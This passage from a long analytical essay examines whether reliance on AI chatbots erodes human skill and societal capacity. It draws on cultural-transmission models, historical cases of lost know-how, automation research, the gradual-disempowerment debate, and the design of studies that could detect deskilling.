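| 67% | about 1,670 | 0 |
| 70% | 1,500 | −0.11β |
| 90% | 500 | −1.21β |

If the 70% stop because a chatbot does the work, the community falls just below the line. The decline would be slow at first, taking about ten generations to undo what 5,000 learners would have gained in one. Applying Henrich's model to delegation is only an illustration, since he wasn't writing about AI and nobody has measured α or β for medicine or programming.

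Losing 70% of learners lowers a skill's rate of improvement by 1.2β whatever the starting number, so even in a country of millions, any skill that was improving more slowly than that would start to decline. But in a country that large, only skills far harder to copy than the one in the example would be improving that slowly. The skills most at risk are specialised ones with few learners to begin with.

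Archaeologists dispute the Tasmanian case itself. Dwight Read argued that the tools suited the way Tasmanians lived, and other researchers have suggested that people gave up fish because they had better food and that they needed fewer bone tools as the climate warmed. On that view, Tasmanians dropped skills that were no longer worth the effort.

The wider evidence on population size is mixed. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared ten Pacific island societies and found that larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools and more complex ones. Mark Collard and colleagues found that hunter-gatherers' tools varied with the risks of their environment, not with population size. In 2016, Krist Vaesen, Collard and two co-authors argued that the models produce Henrich's result only under restrictive assumptions about how people learn. Henrich and others replied, and the dispute continues. In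 a laboratory game run by Maxime Derex and colleagues, larger groups were less likely to lose a complicated design, but the game lasted far less than a generation.

The most serious objection to applying the model to modern societies is that it has no written records or machines. In the model, a master's skill survives only if a living person copies it, so mistakes accumulate from one generation to the next. If every generation could learn from the same textbook, video or AI system, each would start from the same standard. Learners might fall well short of it, but the gap wouldn't grow with each generation. A good teaching machine could also make copying easier. If it lowered α/β from 8 to 7, the community would need only about 620 learners, and the 1,500 who remained would be more than enough.

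### Forgotten know-how and the cost of getting it back

Written records don't always solve the problem, as the United States found with Fogbank, a secret material used in nuclear warheads. The government dismantled the Tennessee plant that had made Fogbank until 1989. When it later needed more to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried by submarines, it had few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew how to make the material had retired or left. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the difficulties added $69 million to costs and delayed the first refurbished warhead by at least a year.

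Better records might not have been enough. According to an account from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the new Fogbank failed at first because modern cleaning methods removed an essential impurity from one of the ingredients. The original makers hadn't known they depended on it. Ide cites an older study by Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who argued that nuclear weapons could in a sense be "disinvented". If one generation of designers left without successors, building a bomb again would be more like inventing it than following instructions.

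Britain paid much more to recover its ability to build nuclear submarines. The shipyard's workforce shrank drastically after the Cold War. By 2009, the next class of submarines, the Astute, was 57 months late and £1.35 billion, or 53%, over budget. Lost expertise was one cause, along with new design software and a poorly written contract. The builders eventually brought in experienced engineers from an American submarine company.

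Both countries recovered the skill within about a decade, at a price they could easily afford. But they were recovering one skill at a time, and they could draw on related expertise at home or in an allied country. A society that had let many professions decline at the same time would have fewer people with related expertise, and it might not find them abroad either if other countries had delegated the same work to the same machines.

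## Does lost skill matter if people and machines together can do more?

Societies have already let an essential skill, farming, become rare and ended up better fed. In 1900, about four in ten American workers farmed. Today fewer than one in fifty do, and most other workers couldn't grow enough to feed themselves. A small number of farmers with tractors, fertiliser and better seed produce far more than the old workforce did. Testing random Americans on growing food without machinery would have shown a collapse in ability over a century in which hunger became much rarer.

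People who expect something similar from language models argue that total capacity is what counts. A patient wants the right diagnosis and doesn't much care whether the doctor could have reached it alone. If a machine does a job better, people could use the years they now put into learning to do it unaided for something else. By this standard, the hypothetical clinic described earlier is a success, because its doctors get 95 out of 100 diagnoses right with software, even though they get only 70 right without it.

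### What AI has added

The Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur, was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics until November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, then proved it with the company's language model, Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the preceding six months. In May, an OpenAI model settled a well-known problem of Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In October, it released hundreds of results at once, 706 according to Williams and 377 according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

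Few people expected this so soon. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann Hypothesis might come in 2050. Alpöge guided Claude for months, so an expert and a machine produced that proof together. Most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, which leaves much less for the expert to do.

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* that compared its diagnostic system with general physicians on simulated cases. Both had to ask questions and order tests before naming a disease. Microsoft AI's own account, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), reports that the AI was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while physicians who could consult reference materials were right on 36%. For more typical emergency cases, it reports 80% and 47%. Margondai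 and colleagues had criticised a 2025 Microsoft preprint, in which physicians averaged 20%, because those physicians couldn't use search engines or ask colleagues. The physicians in the 2026 study could look things up, which answers part of that objection. But a general physician would normally send the hardest cases to a specialist, so the gap between the AI and a whole hospital is probably smaller.

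Experiments in ordinary office work show more modest gains. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found that professionals with a chatbot finished writing tasks more than a third faster, and that graders preferred their work. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues found similar benefits for management consultants on tasks that suited AI. But they also found that people can do worse with AI when they don't know its limits. On a business problem that AI tended to get wrong, about 84% of consultants without AI found the solution, compared with 60 to 70% of those with it. The consultants hadn't had time to lose any skill, so misplaced trust seems to explain the difference.

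### When the tool stops working

A community can have high average output and still face a dangerous shortage. Suppose it needs at least 0.8 units of an essential service and produces 1 unit without AI. With AI it produces 3 units, and the AI works 99% of the time.

| | AI working | AI down | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | – | – | 1 |
| With AI, people keep their skills | 3 | 1 | 2.98 |
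| With AI, people lose half their unaided capacity | 3 | 0.5 | 2.975 |

With AI, average output nearly triples whether a community keeps its unaided capacity or loses half of it. The loss lowers average output by less than 0.2%, but it leaves the community producing less than it needs when the AI goes down. The average therefore shows almost none of the benefit of keeping the skill.

How much this matters depends on how the failures are spread out. An AI that fails one per cent of the time is down for about 88 hours a year. If that comes to fifteen minutes a day, people can wait. If it comes as three and a half days in a row, a society can live off stored food, but some patients will need operations before the AI is working again.

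The harm also depends on how many people lose the service at once. Suppose 100 such communities each use a different AI, and the AIs fail independently. On a typical day, one community runs short and the other 99 have plenty to spare. Total output would fall below what they all need only if nearly ninety AIs failed at once. If they all use the same AI, one failure leaves every community short at the same time, and none can help the others. Engineers call this a common-mode failure.

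Farming has had failures of this kind. In the 1840s, many of Ireland's rural poor lived on potatoes, mostly of a single variety, and a new disease destroyed the crop across the country. About a million people died. Government policy made the famine worse, but a population with more varied crops would have been much less vulnerable.

*Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026) presents an economic model of the same danger, treating reliance on AI much like borrowing. In the model, people's capital is their unaided ability, and their debt is the work they have produced with AI that they couldn't reproduce, check or correct themselves. In normal times the debt doesn't reduce output. When the AI is down, confidently wrong or given a problem it can't handle, output falls in proportion to the debt. The more people rely on the same few systems, the more likely it is that everyone's output falls at once.

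Periods without failures increase the danger, because people judge the risk by how often they have seen failures. Meng takes this idea from the economist Hyman Minsky, who argued that long periods of calm encourage borrowers and banks to take on too much debt. Someone who first expects a 30% chance of failure each year, and lowers that estimate by a tenth after every year without one, will put it below 4% after twenty years. Meanwhile, people practise less and rely on AI more, so the true risk rises. After a failure, people who still have to meet the same targets may turn to AI more, to make up for skills they no longer have.

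When people in the model decide how much to use AI, they ignore three costs to others:

- Their reliance makes a general failure more likely and more harmful.
- Society has fewer people who can spot the AI's mistakes and teach the next generation.
- Their higher output raises the standard that others have to meet, which pushes those people to use AI more as well.

Meng proposes a tax on AI use to cover these costs. The tax would rise during quiet periods, when people take on the most risk.

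The model contains no data, and much of its alarming conclusion comes from its assumptions. It assumes that debt grows by itself faster than skills fade, and that AI gets worse as people use it more, although real models have improved quickly while their use has spread. The proof that dependence keeps rising also leaves out the practice that people choose to do elsewhere in the model. Meng acknowledges that people who understood how the risk builds up might not grow complacent, and that the model ignores AI's use as a teacher. The model is more useful for explaining how a quiet period could mislead people than for forecasting.

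A single fault in ordinary software can disrupt many organizations at once. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and researchers at the University of California, San Diego, later found signs of disruption at about a third of the more than 2,200 American hospitals they checked. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, interrupted both ChatGPT and its competitor Claude for several hours, so anyone who kept one as a backup for the other could have lost access to both.

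When OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in spring 2023 after a data protection order, the sudden loss gave some idea of what happens to people who have come to rely on it. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for getting around the block also rose, so some of them had probably regained access instead of adjusting to work without it. ChatGPT was only four months old and the programmers still had their own skills to fall back on, so the drop was probably due to disrupted routines, not lost skill.

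A second machine may often be a cheaper backup than a skilled person. Anyone with suitable hardware can download some language models and run them offline, so a hospital with one on its own server could keep using it during a Cloudflare outage. If two systems each fail 1% of the time and their failures are unrelated, both will be down at the same time for less than an hour a year. But a power cut could stop both, and models that learned from similar data may give the same wrong answers.

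### Checking a machine that is usually right

Wrong answers from a machine are harder to detect than an outage, because the machine still appears to be working and somebody has to notice the mistakes.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why people are badly placed to supervise automated systems. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, which includes the hardest parts. Operators then spend most of their time watching a machine that hardly ever fails, and people can't concentrate on that for long. When it does fail, they have to take over in unusual conditions, using skills they rarely practise. The first supervisors of an automated plant can take over because they once ran it by hand, but their successors never did. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because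 their operators get the least practice.

In the 2014 study mentioned earlier, Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots generally flew well by hand, even those who said they seldom did so. They had more trouble with tasks that required judgement, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. Those whose minds had wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks. The researchers had no earlier scores for the same pilots, so they couldn't measure how much skill the pilots had lost.

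The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 involved both kinds of failure. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot switched itself off. One pilot then pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The crew never recognised the stall, and about four minutes later the aircraft hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

Even so, flying has become much safer as cockpits have become more automated. Arnold Barnett of MIT and a colleague estimated that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. Better engines, weather forecasts and air traffic control account for part of this, but automation also prevents many mistakes. Even if pilots have become somewhat worse at diagnosing failures, passengers are safer overall. People who care about total capacity probably have no better real example.

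Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The combination outperformed people alone when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. It also tended to do worse than the better of the two when making decisions. Results were better for creating something such as a text or an image, though few of the experiments tested creative tasks.

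Most of these experiments predate current language models, and many used simple programs that sort cases into categories. Margondai and colleagues also point out that the results varied enormously, so the average is a poor guide to how any particular team will perform.

A person who reviews a good AI's answers can make the results worse. Suppose an AI gets 90 cases in 100 right and a reviewer overrules it 12 times, correcting four mistakes but spoiling eight right answers. Together they get only 86 right. A more accurate AI is harder to improve on because it leaves fewer mistakes to catch. If it gets 99 right, a reviewer who always catches the one mistake but wrongly rejects 2% of the right answers will still do more harm than good.

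As machines improve, the case for human checkers becomes weaker on average, even if people lose no skill. But that average treats all mistakes as equally serious. A pharmacist who mistakenly delays two routine prescriptions but stops one fatal dose does more good than harm.

In mathematics, computers can check proofs that people can't follow. Alpöge released the Riemann proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. An attempt at a written version passed 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). The day after the proof's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved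 the right statement, and several separate programs had checked the steps.

This needed far less expertise than reading the proof would have, but it did need some. Specialists had already made sure that the formal statement meant what mathematicians intended, and others had to make the checking programs trustworthy. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in such programs, which led to a checker with a formal proof of its own correctness.

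A society can therefore verify work far beyond anyone's understanding, as long as it can say exactly what counts as a right answer. Nobody can define a right answer that exactly for a treatment plan or a school reform. Even in mathematics, people want more than a verified proof. Mathematicians were already fairly sure the hypothesis was true and hoped a proof would give them new ideas. They now have to extract those ideas from the code, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that to take years.

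### Skill and bargaining power are different things

Suppose the machines never broke down or made mistakes. People could still lose influence if nobody needed their work.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because they need people. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them educated and healthy. It also needs soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. Companies need workers and customers. People rarely notice this dependence because they have never lived without it, but Kulveit and colleagues think it does even more to keep institutions responsive than voting and consumer choice, which give people some direct control.

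If AI does the work, the policing and the administration, that protection weakens. This can happen without anyone planning it, because companies and governments that keep people in important roles may lose to rivals that don't. The changes can also reinforce one another. If people lose their wages and live on state payments, for example, they depend more on the government just as it depends less on them. In the milder version of this future, people grow richer while losing their say over how the economy develops. In the worse one, machines outbid people for land and energy, leaving them struggling to meet basic needs.

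Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to states that live mainly on oil revenue and are less accountable to their citizens. Political scientists disagree about how much oil revenue reduces accountability. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may be able to outlast the dependence on citizens that helped to create them.

Tom Davidson, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, makes the most detailed objections in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*. Davidson argues that even if wages disappear, people will still own the machines and receive the income from them. In Davidson's view, the story is convincing only if AI systems don't do what people want or if power ends up with a small group of owners and officials. Davidson finds it hard to see why that group would let itself lose control, and guesses that a future in which everybody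 loses control despite having obedient AI is about ten times less likely than either of those two outcomes. Davidson adds that a gradual process would give people time to respond, and that handing decisions to AI that serves them could be an improvement.

The point about ownership is right, but it does little to reassure people who own almost nothing. Most households live on wages. If power passes to a few hundred owners and officials, everyone else will have lost influence in much the way Kulveit and colleagues fear. Capital income is also less secure than the ability to work, because it depends on the state continuing to protect property, whereas people who lose their savings can earn more as long as employers need them.

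*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* raises the separate problem that the argument assumes institutions serve people reasonably well today. If they don't, people may already lack the means to correct them. That would make the danger more immediate, but it would also be harder to say how much of it AI would cause.

People can lose bargaining power without losing skill, or the reverse. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* describes bargaining power as a kind of veto that people hold because they can withdraw their contribution. Handloom weavers in nineteenth-century England were still skilled when power looms arrived, but their pay collapsed because manufacturers no longer needed them. Lorry drivers who can't find their way without satellite navigation have lost a skill, but they could still empty the shops by going on strike. Teaching people to work without AI would therefore do little to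 preserve their influence if nobody needed that work.

The two losses are connected in at least one way, because people need to understand a decision to challenge it. Subramanyam Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a cycle in which institutions treat human judgement as slow and expensive, delegate more, and leave people less able to contest the results. But not everybody needs this ability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that people can keep meaningful control without supervising every action or understanding every component, provided their institutions can still challenge decisions and change how AI is used. Keeping that control requires some experts, as well as legal rights that don't depend on people's economic usefulness.

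### What it costs to keep skills in reserve

A society can use machines and still pay some people to stay in practice. In the earlier example, the community needs 0.8 units during an outage. It could produce exactly that if 60% of people kept their full unaided capacity and the rest lost half of theirs. If that 60% spent 5% of their working time practising, average output would fall by roughly 3%, from 2.975 to about 2.89. The community could keep fewer people in practice if they did only the most essential work in an emergency.

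Keeping a skill in reserve can take very little teaching time. The US Naval Academy stopped requiring its students to learn navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, then brought it back in 2015 because an enemy could jam or hack satellite navigation. The new course began with about three hours of teaching. An experienced navigator with a sextant can find a ship's position to within a mile or two, which is much worse than GPS but good enough to cross an ocean. Three hours is too little to make anyone experienced, but it mainly ensures that officers know the method exists and that the academy keeps the people and books needed to teach it.

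In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often on suitable flights. Later that year it required extra training in recovering from stalls and monitoring the aircraft, among other things. It estimated that the new rule would cost the industry between $274 million and $354 million and bring benefits of $689 million. Casner's results suggest that pilots need to practise working out what has gone wrong as well as flying by hand, since their hand-flying skills held up best. Similarly, a doctor who uses diagnostic software would need to practise reasoning through difficult cases.

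Meng suggests a "cognitive reserve" rule, modelled on the requirement that banks hold enough capital to absorb losses. The comparison is limited because nobody can measure people's ability to manage without AI the way accountants can value a bank's assets. Professional examinations without AI would be more practical, as would drills in which an organisation must work without its usual software.

Competition makes it easy for firms to neglect reserves of skill, even cheap ones, because a firm whose staff stay in practice can look slow until something fails. Rohde adds that when governments see AI as a contest between nations, slowing down to protect human abilities can look like weakness. Part of the benefit of practice, as with training, goes to other people, so professions or governments may have to require it and help pay for it.

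Drills that involve real work make that work worse. In the hypothetical clinic, switching off the software for a day would leave 25 more patients in every hundred with the wrong diagnosis. The doctors would do better to practise on old cases with known outcomes, just as pilots rehearse engine failures in a simulator.

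## What observations would tell the two views apart?

Much of the cited evidence fits both views. People who have just lost access to a chatbot do worse for a while, whether they have lost the skill or only need a little practice. A forum loses posts whether programmers have stopped solving problems or now solve them somewhere else. The table separates such results from those that would count against one view. "Shrinking capacity" is the view that dependence on chatbots makes a society less capable, and "earlier tools" is the view that chatbots will do about as little harm as calculators did.

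| What to measure | Both views predict (settles nothing) | Shrinking capacity predicts | Earlier tools predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users' unaided scores over several years | Lower scores just after they lose the chatbot | The gap with similar light users keeps widening | The gap levels off or closes |
| Other skills | Some loss in the skill people hand over | Losses in tasks they still do themselves | No loss elsewhere |
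| Recovery when practice resumes | Some improvement | Much of the loss remains after months | Most of the skill returns within weeks |
| People who learned the basics first | They do better than people who didn't | They also fall behind non-users in time | They keep up with non-users |
| New experts | Fewer jobs for beginners | A decade later, fewer people can pass the old unaided exams | As many can pass as before |
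| Public contributions to knowledge | Fewer forum posts | Solutions to new problems spread more slowly | Solutions spread as fast by other routes |
| Performance in outages | Output falls below its level with AI | Output stays below its level before AI | Output returns to about its level before AI |

The right baseline for the last row is performance before AI. Suppose a programmer fixed 10 bugs a week before AI, fixes 15 with it, and fixes 10 during an outage. Output has dropped by a third, but the programmer has lost no skill. A drop to 7 would suggest a loss of skill if it lasted too long to be just the result of disrupted routines.

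The answer may also differ between groups. Chatbots could be like calculators for adults but much worse for nine-year-olds. People who expect machines to more than make up for lost skill could accept every prediction in the third column except perhaps the last.

### How large a study has to be

A yearly loss too small for most experiments to detect can still matter if it accumulates. If unaided ability fell by 0.05 SD a year, the total drop after six years would be 0.3 SD, enough to halve the pool of potential experts in the earlier example.

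Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.05 SD between two equal groups, and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no difference. The number of people they need in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here d is the difference measured in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance. With d = 0.05, this gives 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.0025, or about 6,300 people per group.

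| True difference | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.5 SD | 63 |
| 0.2 SD | 392 |
| 0.1 SD | about 1,570 |
| 0.05 SD | about 6,300 |

Few studies are close to the size needed. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) lists 14 randomised trials that gave some students AI and then tested everyone without it. The trials ranged from 69 to 1,423 participants and had 5,335 in total, fewer than a single group would need here. The median trial had about 230 participants. Split evenly, a trial of that size can reliably detect only differences of 0.37 SD or more, so finding no difference would not rule out a loss of 0.05 SD a year. In December 2026, the *Impact* list kept by Stanford's SCALE Initiative had 172 entries for randomised trials of AI in education, so researchers are running many trials, but mostly small ones.

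If people are tested before the study starts and those scores correlate at 0.7 with their final ones, the study needs about half as many people. Most other complications raise the number. If 80% of the group assigned to use AI do so, but 30% of the group assigned to avoid it also use it, the measured effect halves and the study needs four times as many people. Assigning whole schools instead of individual pupils raises the number even more, because pupils at the same school resemble one another. With 130 pupils per school and a tenth of the variation in scores lying between schools, the trial needs about 14 times as many pupils.

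### Trials that last for months

Researchers can no longer compare most heavy users with people who have never tried a chatbot, so a long trial may have to take chatbots away from people who already use them. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that this is practical. The researchers recruited 625 American ChatGPT users who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and randomly assigned them to stop for two weeks or one day. Software blocked more than 30 AI assistants. The two-week group became slightly less lonely, but the researchers didn't test anyone's skills.

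If this study added tests of writing and reasoning, it would directly measure whether skills recover once people practise again. Paying 6,300 people $40 a week for a year would cost about $13 million, which is a lot for a university but not for a large AI company.

Dropouts could distort the result. Two weeks after the experiment ended, 76% of the two-week group answered a follow-up survey, compared with 66% of the others. Over a year, the people who struggled most without AI might leave, which would make quitting look easier than it is. People who would refuse $40 a week to stop using AI would never join, and they may be the most dependent. Others would be tempted to use AI anyway. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), 62% of participants who had worked without an AI assistant were interested in seeing it afterwards.

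A good trial also needs several kinds of test. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) distinguishes whether AI corrects someone's answer now, whether that person then judges new claims better alone, and whether their ability changes over time. It describes a four-week study in which people judged new items straight after using AI, and their accuracy declined from week to week. The study had no comparison group working without AI, so the decline may have had another cause, such as boredom.

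Delayed tests work best when students don't expect them. Contractor and Reyes didn't tell their students they would be tested again a week later, and hardly any looked up the topic in between. Supervision also matters. Nobody broke the rules on the second test, but on the first, students who had been allowed AI were about ten percentage points more likely to admit doing so, which the researchers estimate could explain up to 22% of that group's higher scores.

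A trial that started in 2027 and followed people for three years could report around 2031. It would be the best evidence on the first three rows of the table if it tested people at least three times. With only two tests, researchers couldn't tell a gap that keeps widening from one that has levelled off.

### The trial under way in Estonia

A much larger trial is already running in Estonia, whose AI Leap programme gives upper secondary pupils a version of ChatGPT that responds with questions instead of answers. OpenAI's *The Future Starts in This Room* describes a 12-month randomised trial of roughly 20,000 pupils, with the University of Tartu and Stanford as partners. If researchers assigned that many pupils individually to two equal groups, they could detect a difference of about 0.04 SD.

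The measures in OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) include critical thinking, creativity and memory, tested before, during and after pupils have access to the app. These tests could show whether effects spread beyond the subjects pupils study with it. But pupils take the tests through ChatGPT, so someone has to make sure they don't get help from another chatbot.

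The trial may not be able to show what happens without AI. Jaan Aru, a Tartu researcher working on the study, told a meeting in October 2025 that the ideal trial would assign schools at random, but that politics and ethics ruled this out, according to the minutes (Lehis and Vilo, 2025, *Eesti Teaduste Akadeemia tehisaru ja aju komisjoni koosoleku protokoll*). Apolitical's *AI Leap* reports that all 154 upper secondary schools were included from the start and that between 64% and 90% of students already used commercial chatbots for schoolwork. Neither Apolitical nor OpenAI explains what the researchers assign at random. If they assign different versions of the app, the trial can show which version teaches better, but not whether students would learn more without a chatbot.

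Low use could also hide an effect. By March 2026, 7,700 pupils had activated accounts, and just under half of them, or fewer than one in five of all the pupils, used the app each week. Apolitical expected findings later in 2026. OpenAI helped build the app and is taking part in the study, so outside researchers should be able to check the data.

### Comparing places and times

When schools or firms adopt AI at different times, researchers can also check whether scores change as each one starts. AI Leap offers a chance to do this. Visak (2025), who heads the programme, planned to add 38,000 pupils from vocational schools and new tenth-grade classes in the 2026/27 school year, and Eurydice, a European network that reports on education systems, confirmed the expansion in November 2026. A first comparison could be ready in late 2027. However, vocational pupils differ from the first group in many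 ways, and most probably used ChatGPT before their schools joined. Estonian World's *Estonia remains among the world's best education systems in PISA 2025* also reports that the country's reading score was already its lowest ever. A further fall therefore wouldn't show that AI Leap had done harm.

ChatGPT reached most countries at the same time, while schools were still recovering from the pandemic, which makes its effect on test scores hard to isolate. *Little Impact of ChatGPT Availability on High School Student Test Score Performance* (2026) therefore compares American areas by how much ChatGPT use dropped during the summer holidays of 2023 and 2024. The areas with the largest drops were presumably using it most for schoolwork, and their high-school scores did no worse than those elsewhere. As a check, the study also tested for an effect on younger children, especially eight- to eleven-year-olds,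 who were unlikely to use ChatGPT for school. An apparent effect on them would have pointed to some other cause, such as richer areas recovering faster from the pandemic.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reaches a gloomier conclusion from millions of exercises on a commercial learning platform. It compares mathematics problems that are easy to hand to AI with other problems, and supervised work with unsupervised work, over the nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. Students spent less time on the problems and learned less from them. This and the earlier finding could both be right, because these exercises are a small part of what a state exam covers. Averages for whole areas can also hide pupils who lost as much as others gained.

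Researchers can get answers more quickly from bans and outages, often within weeks, because the change is sudden and people don't choose it. But some people get around them. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimated that Italy's 2023 ChatGPT ban immediately lowered the average productivity of the country's software developers by 8.7%. If four in ten had gotten around the ban, the fall among the rest would have been 14.5%.

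Most outages are also too short to separate lost skill from a disrupted routine. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), knowledge workers kept diaries about going without language models. Diaries can show which tasks people find hard to resume, but not how well they do them. A better test would compare people's output during an outage with their output before they adopted AI. Recent recruits have no such record, so employers would have to compare them with earlier recruits at the same stage.

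### Brothers, surveys and paired exams

Researchers could repeat the Norwegian comparison of brothers for the chatbot era. A man born in 2003 had reached the usual testing age when ChatGPT came out. A brother born in 2010 was about 12 then and will reach that age in 2028 or 2029. Men who started school after ChatGPT's release won't take the test until about 2035.

If younger brothers scored lower than their older brothers, that would again rule out changes in which families have children as the cause, but the cause could still be phones, social media or school reforms, which changed over the same years. Researchers could narrow down the cause by comparing families whose younger son attended a school that restricted chatbots with families whose younger son didn't.

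The next PISA round is due in 2029, with results probably in 2030. Its pupils were about nine when ChatGPT appeared, whereas those tested in 2025 were about 13. The case against AI would be stronger if scores fell fastest among the pupils and countries that used chatbots most to write their assignments, and much weaker if scores recovered while use kept rising. The usual doubts about effort and about who chooses to use AI would remain.

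The last two rounds of the OECD's adult skills survey were about a decade apart, so another at the same interval would come in the early 2030s. It could help separate deskilling from never-skilling, because people who were 40 in the last round learned to read and calculate long before chatbots. Researchers could test a new sample of people from the same birth years at 50, and compare the change in average scores since 40 with the change in earlier generations between those ages. A larger fall would suggest that adults were losing skills they once had, although new working habits unrelated to AI could have the same effect.

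Paired exams would measure the two kinds of capacity most directly. Each candidate would take two equally difficult papers, one with AI and one without, in random order. A school or profession could get its first results within a year, but it would need to repeat the exam for five or ten years to find a trend. It should also record what the AI scores alone. Otherwise, better software could raise the aided marks each year while candidates contributed less. Both papers would have to count towards the final grade, or candidates might not try on the unaided one.

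### Measuring effort and tracing knowledge

Kallel and El Louadi propose measuring effort elasticity, on which the model of knowledge collapse depends, by studying firms or teams that receive AI assistants at different times. Researchers would record how much unaided work people do before and after they receive the assistant, such as the hours they spend or the decisions they make without it.

They would also need to know how much the assistant reduces the reward for learning. Suppose it cuts that reward by 20%, and people who used to spend ten hours a week working things out now spend six. The elasticity is ln(0.6) ÷ ln(0.8), or about 2.3. If they spend only four hours, it is 4.1, just above the level at which knowledge can collapse. An experiment could set the reward by paying people different amounts for correct unaided answers.

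Kallel and El Louadi recommend counting people who contribute less separately from those who stop contributing, because they expect a collapse to come mainly from the second group. They warn that workers' response in the first few months may differ a lot from their response over decades, after training rules and professional habits have changed. Researchers could make a first estimate within a year or two of a rollout, but it would provide little evidence about the long run.

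Researchers could follow a new problem to tell whether knowledge is being lost or has only moved to private chats, which counting public posts can't show. When an update breaks a widely used program, they could measure how long it takes before most people who ask a colleague, a search engine or a chatbot get the right fix. That time should stay the same or get shorter if knowledge has only moved, and get longer if it is being lost, because many people will have to discover the same fix separately. AI companies' private records would help, though few companies are likely to share them without an agreement that protects users' privacy.

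Kallel and El Louadi think the most useful test of the theory is whether AI's advice eventually gets worse in subjects that lose shared knowledge. This hasn't happened in programming so far.

### Would a tipping point look different from a slow decline?

A society could lose ability gradually, or reach a point beyond which the loss continues by itself. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* shows how the two might differ. It follows fluid intelligence (X), the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, and crystallised intelligence (Y), the knowledge and skills people have acquired. Both use the familiar IQ scale. Without AI, they change each year by roughly

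dX/dt = 8.37 − 0.244X + 0.125Y

dY/dt = 2.13 − 0.155Y + 0.161X

The last term in each equation is the support one ability gives the other. People use reasoning to gain knowledge, and knowledge helps them reason. With these numbers, X settles at about 88 and Y at about 105.

AI can strengthen or weaken any of these links, so the model allows for improvement as well as decline. One possibility is that AI weakens the link from reasoning to knowledge (0.161), because people who get answers from a machine do less of the reasoning that builds knowledge. The link weakens further as machines become more capable. The table gives the level at which Y settles if extremely capable machines would halve the link, and if they would reverse it, so that reasoning reduced knowledge.

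| Added machine capability | Y if the effect is mild | Y if the effect is strong |
|---|---|---|
| No effect of AI | 105 | 105 |
| 0 | 97 | 83 |
| 6 | 93 | 70 |
| 10 | 90 | 55 |
| 12 | 88 | No stable level |

In the mild case, each unit of added machine capability lowers scores by less than one point, and scores settle at a new level whenever machines stop improving. In the strong case, the drop per unit grows from about two points to nearly four. Once capability reaches a value just below 12, scores no longer have a stable level and keep falling even if machines improve no further.

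Slower recovery from disturbances, such as long school closures, would be a warning of a tipping point. As the tipping point approaches, scores take longer and longer to return to their usual level, with recovery time nearly doubling each time the remaining distance falls by three quarters. In a slow decline far from any tipping point, recovery times would change much less.

This warning would probably come too late to be useful. In the equations, the lasting part of a disturbance takes about 14 years to halve even without AI, so researchers would need decades of scores to notice that recovery had slowed. Scores that fall faster with each improvement in AI would be easier to spot, but other causes can also speed up a decline, as happened with reading scores before chatbots arrived.

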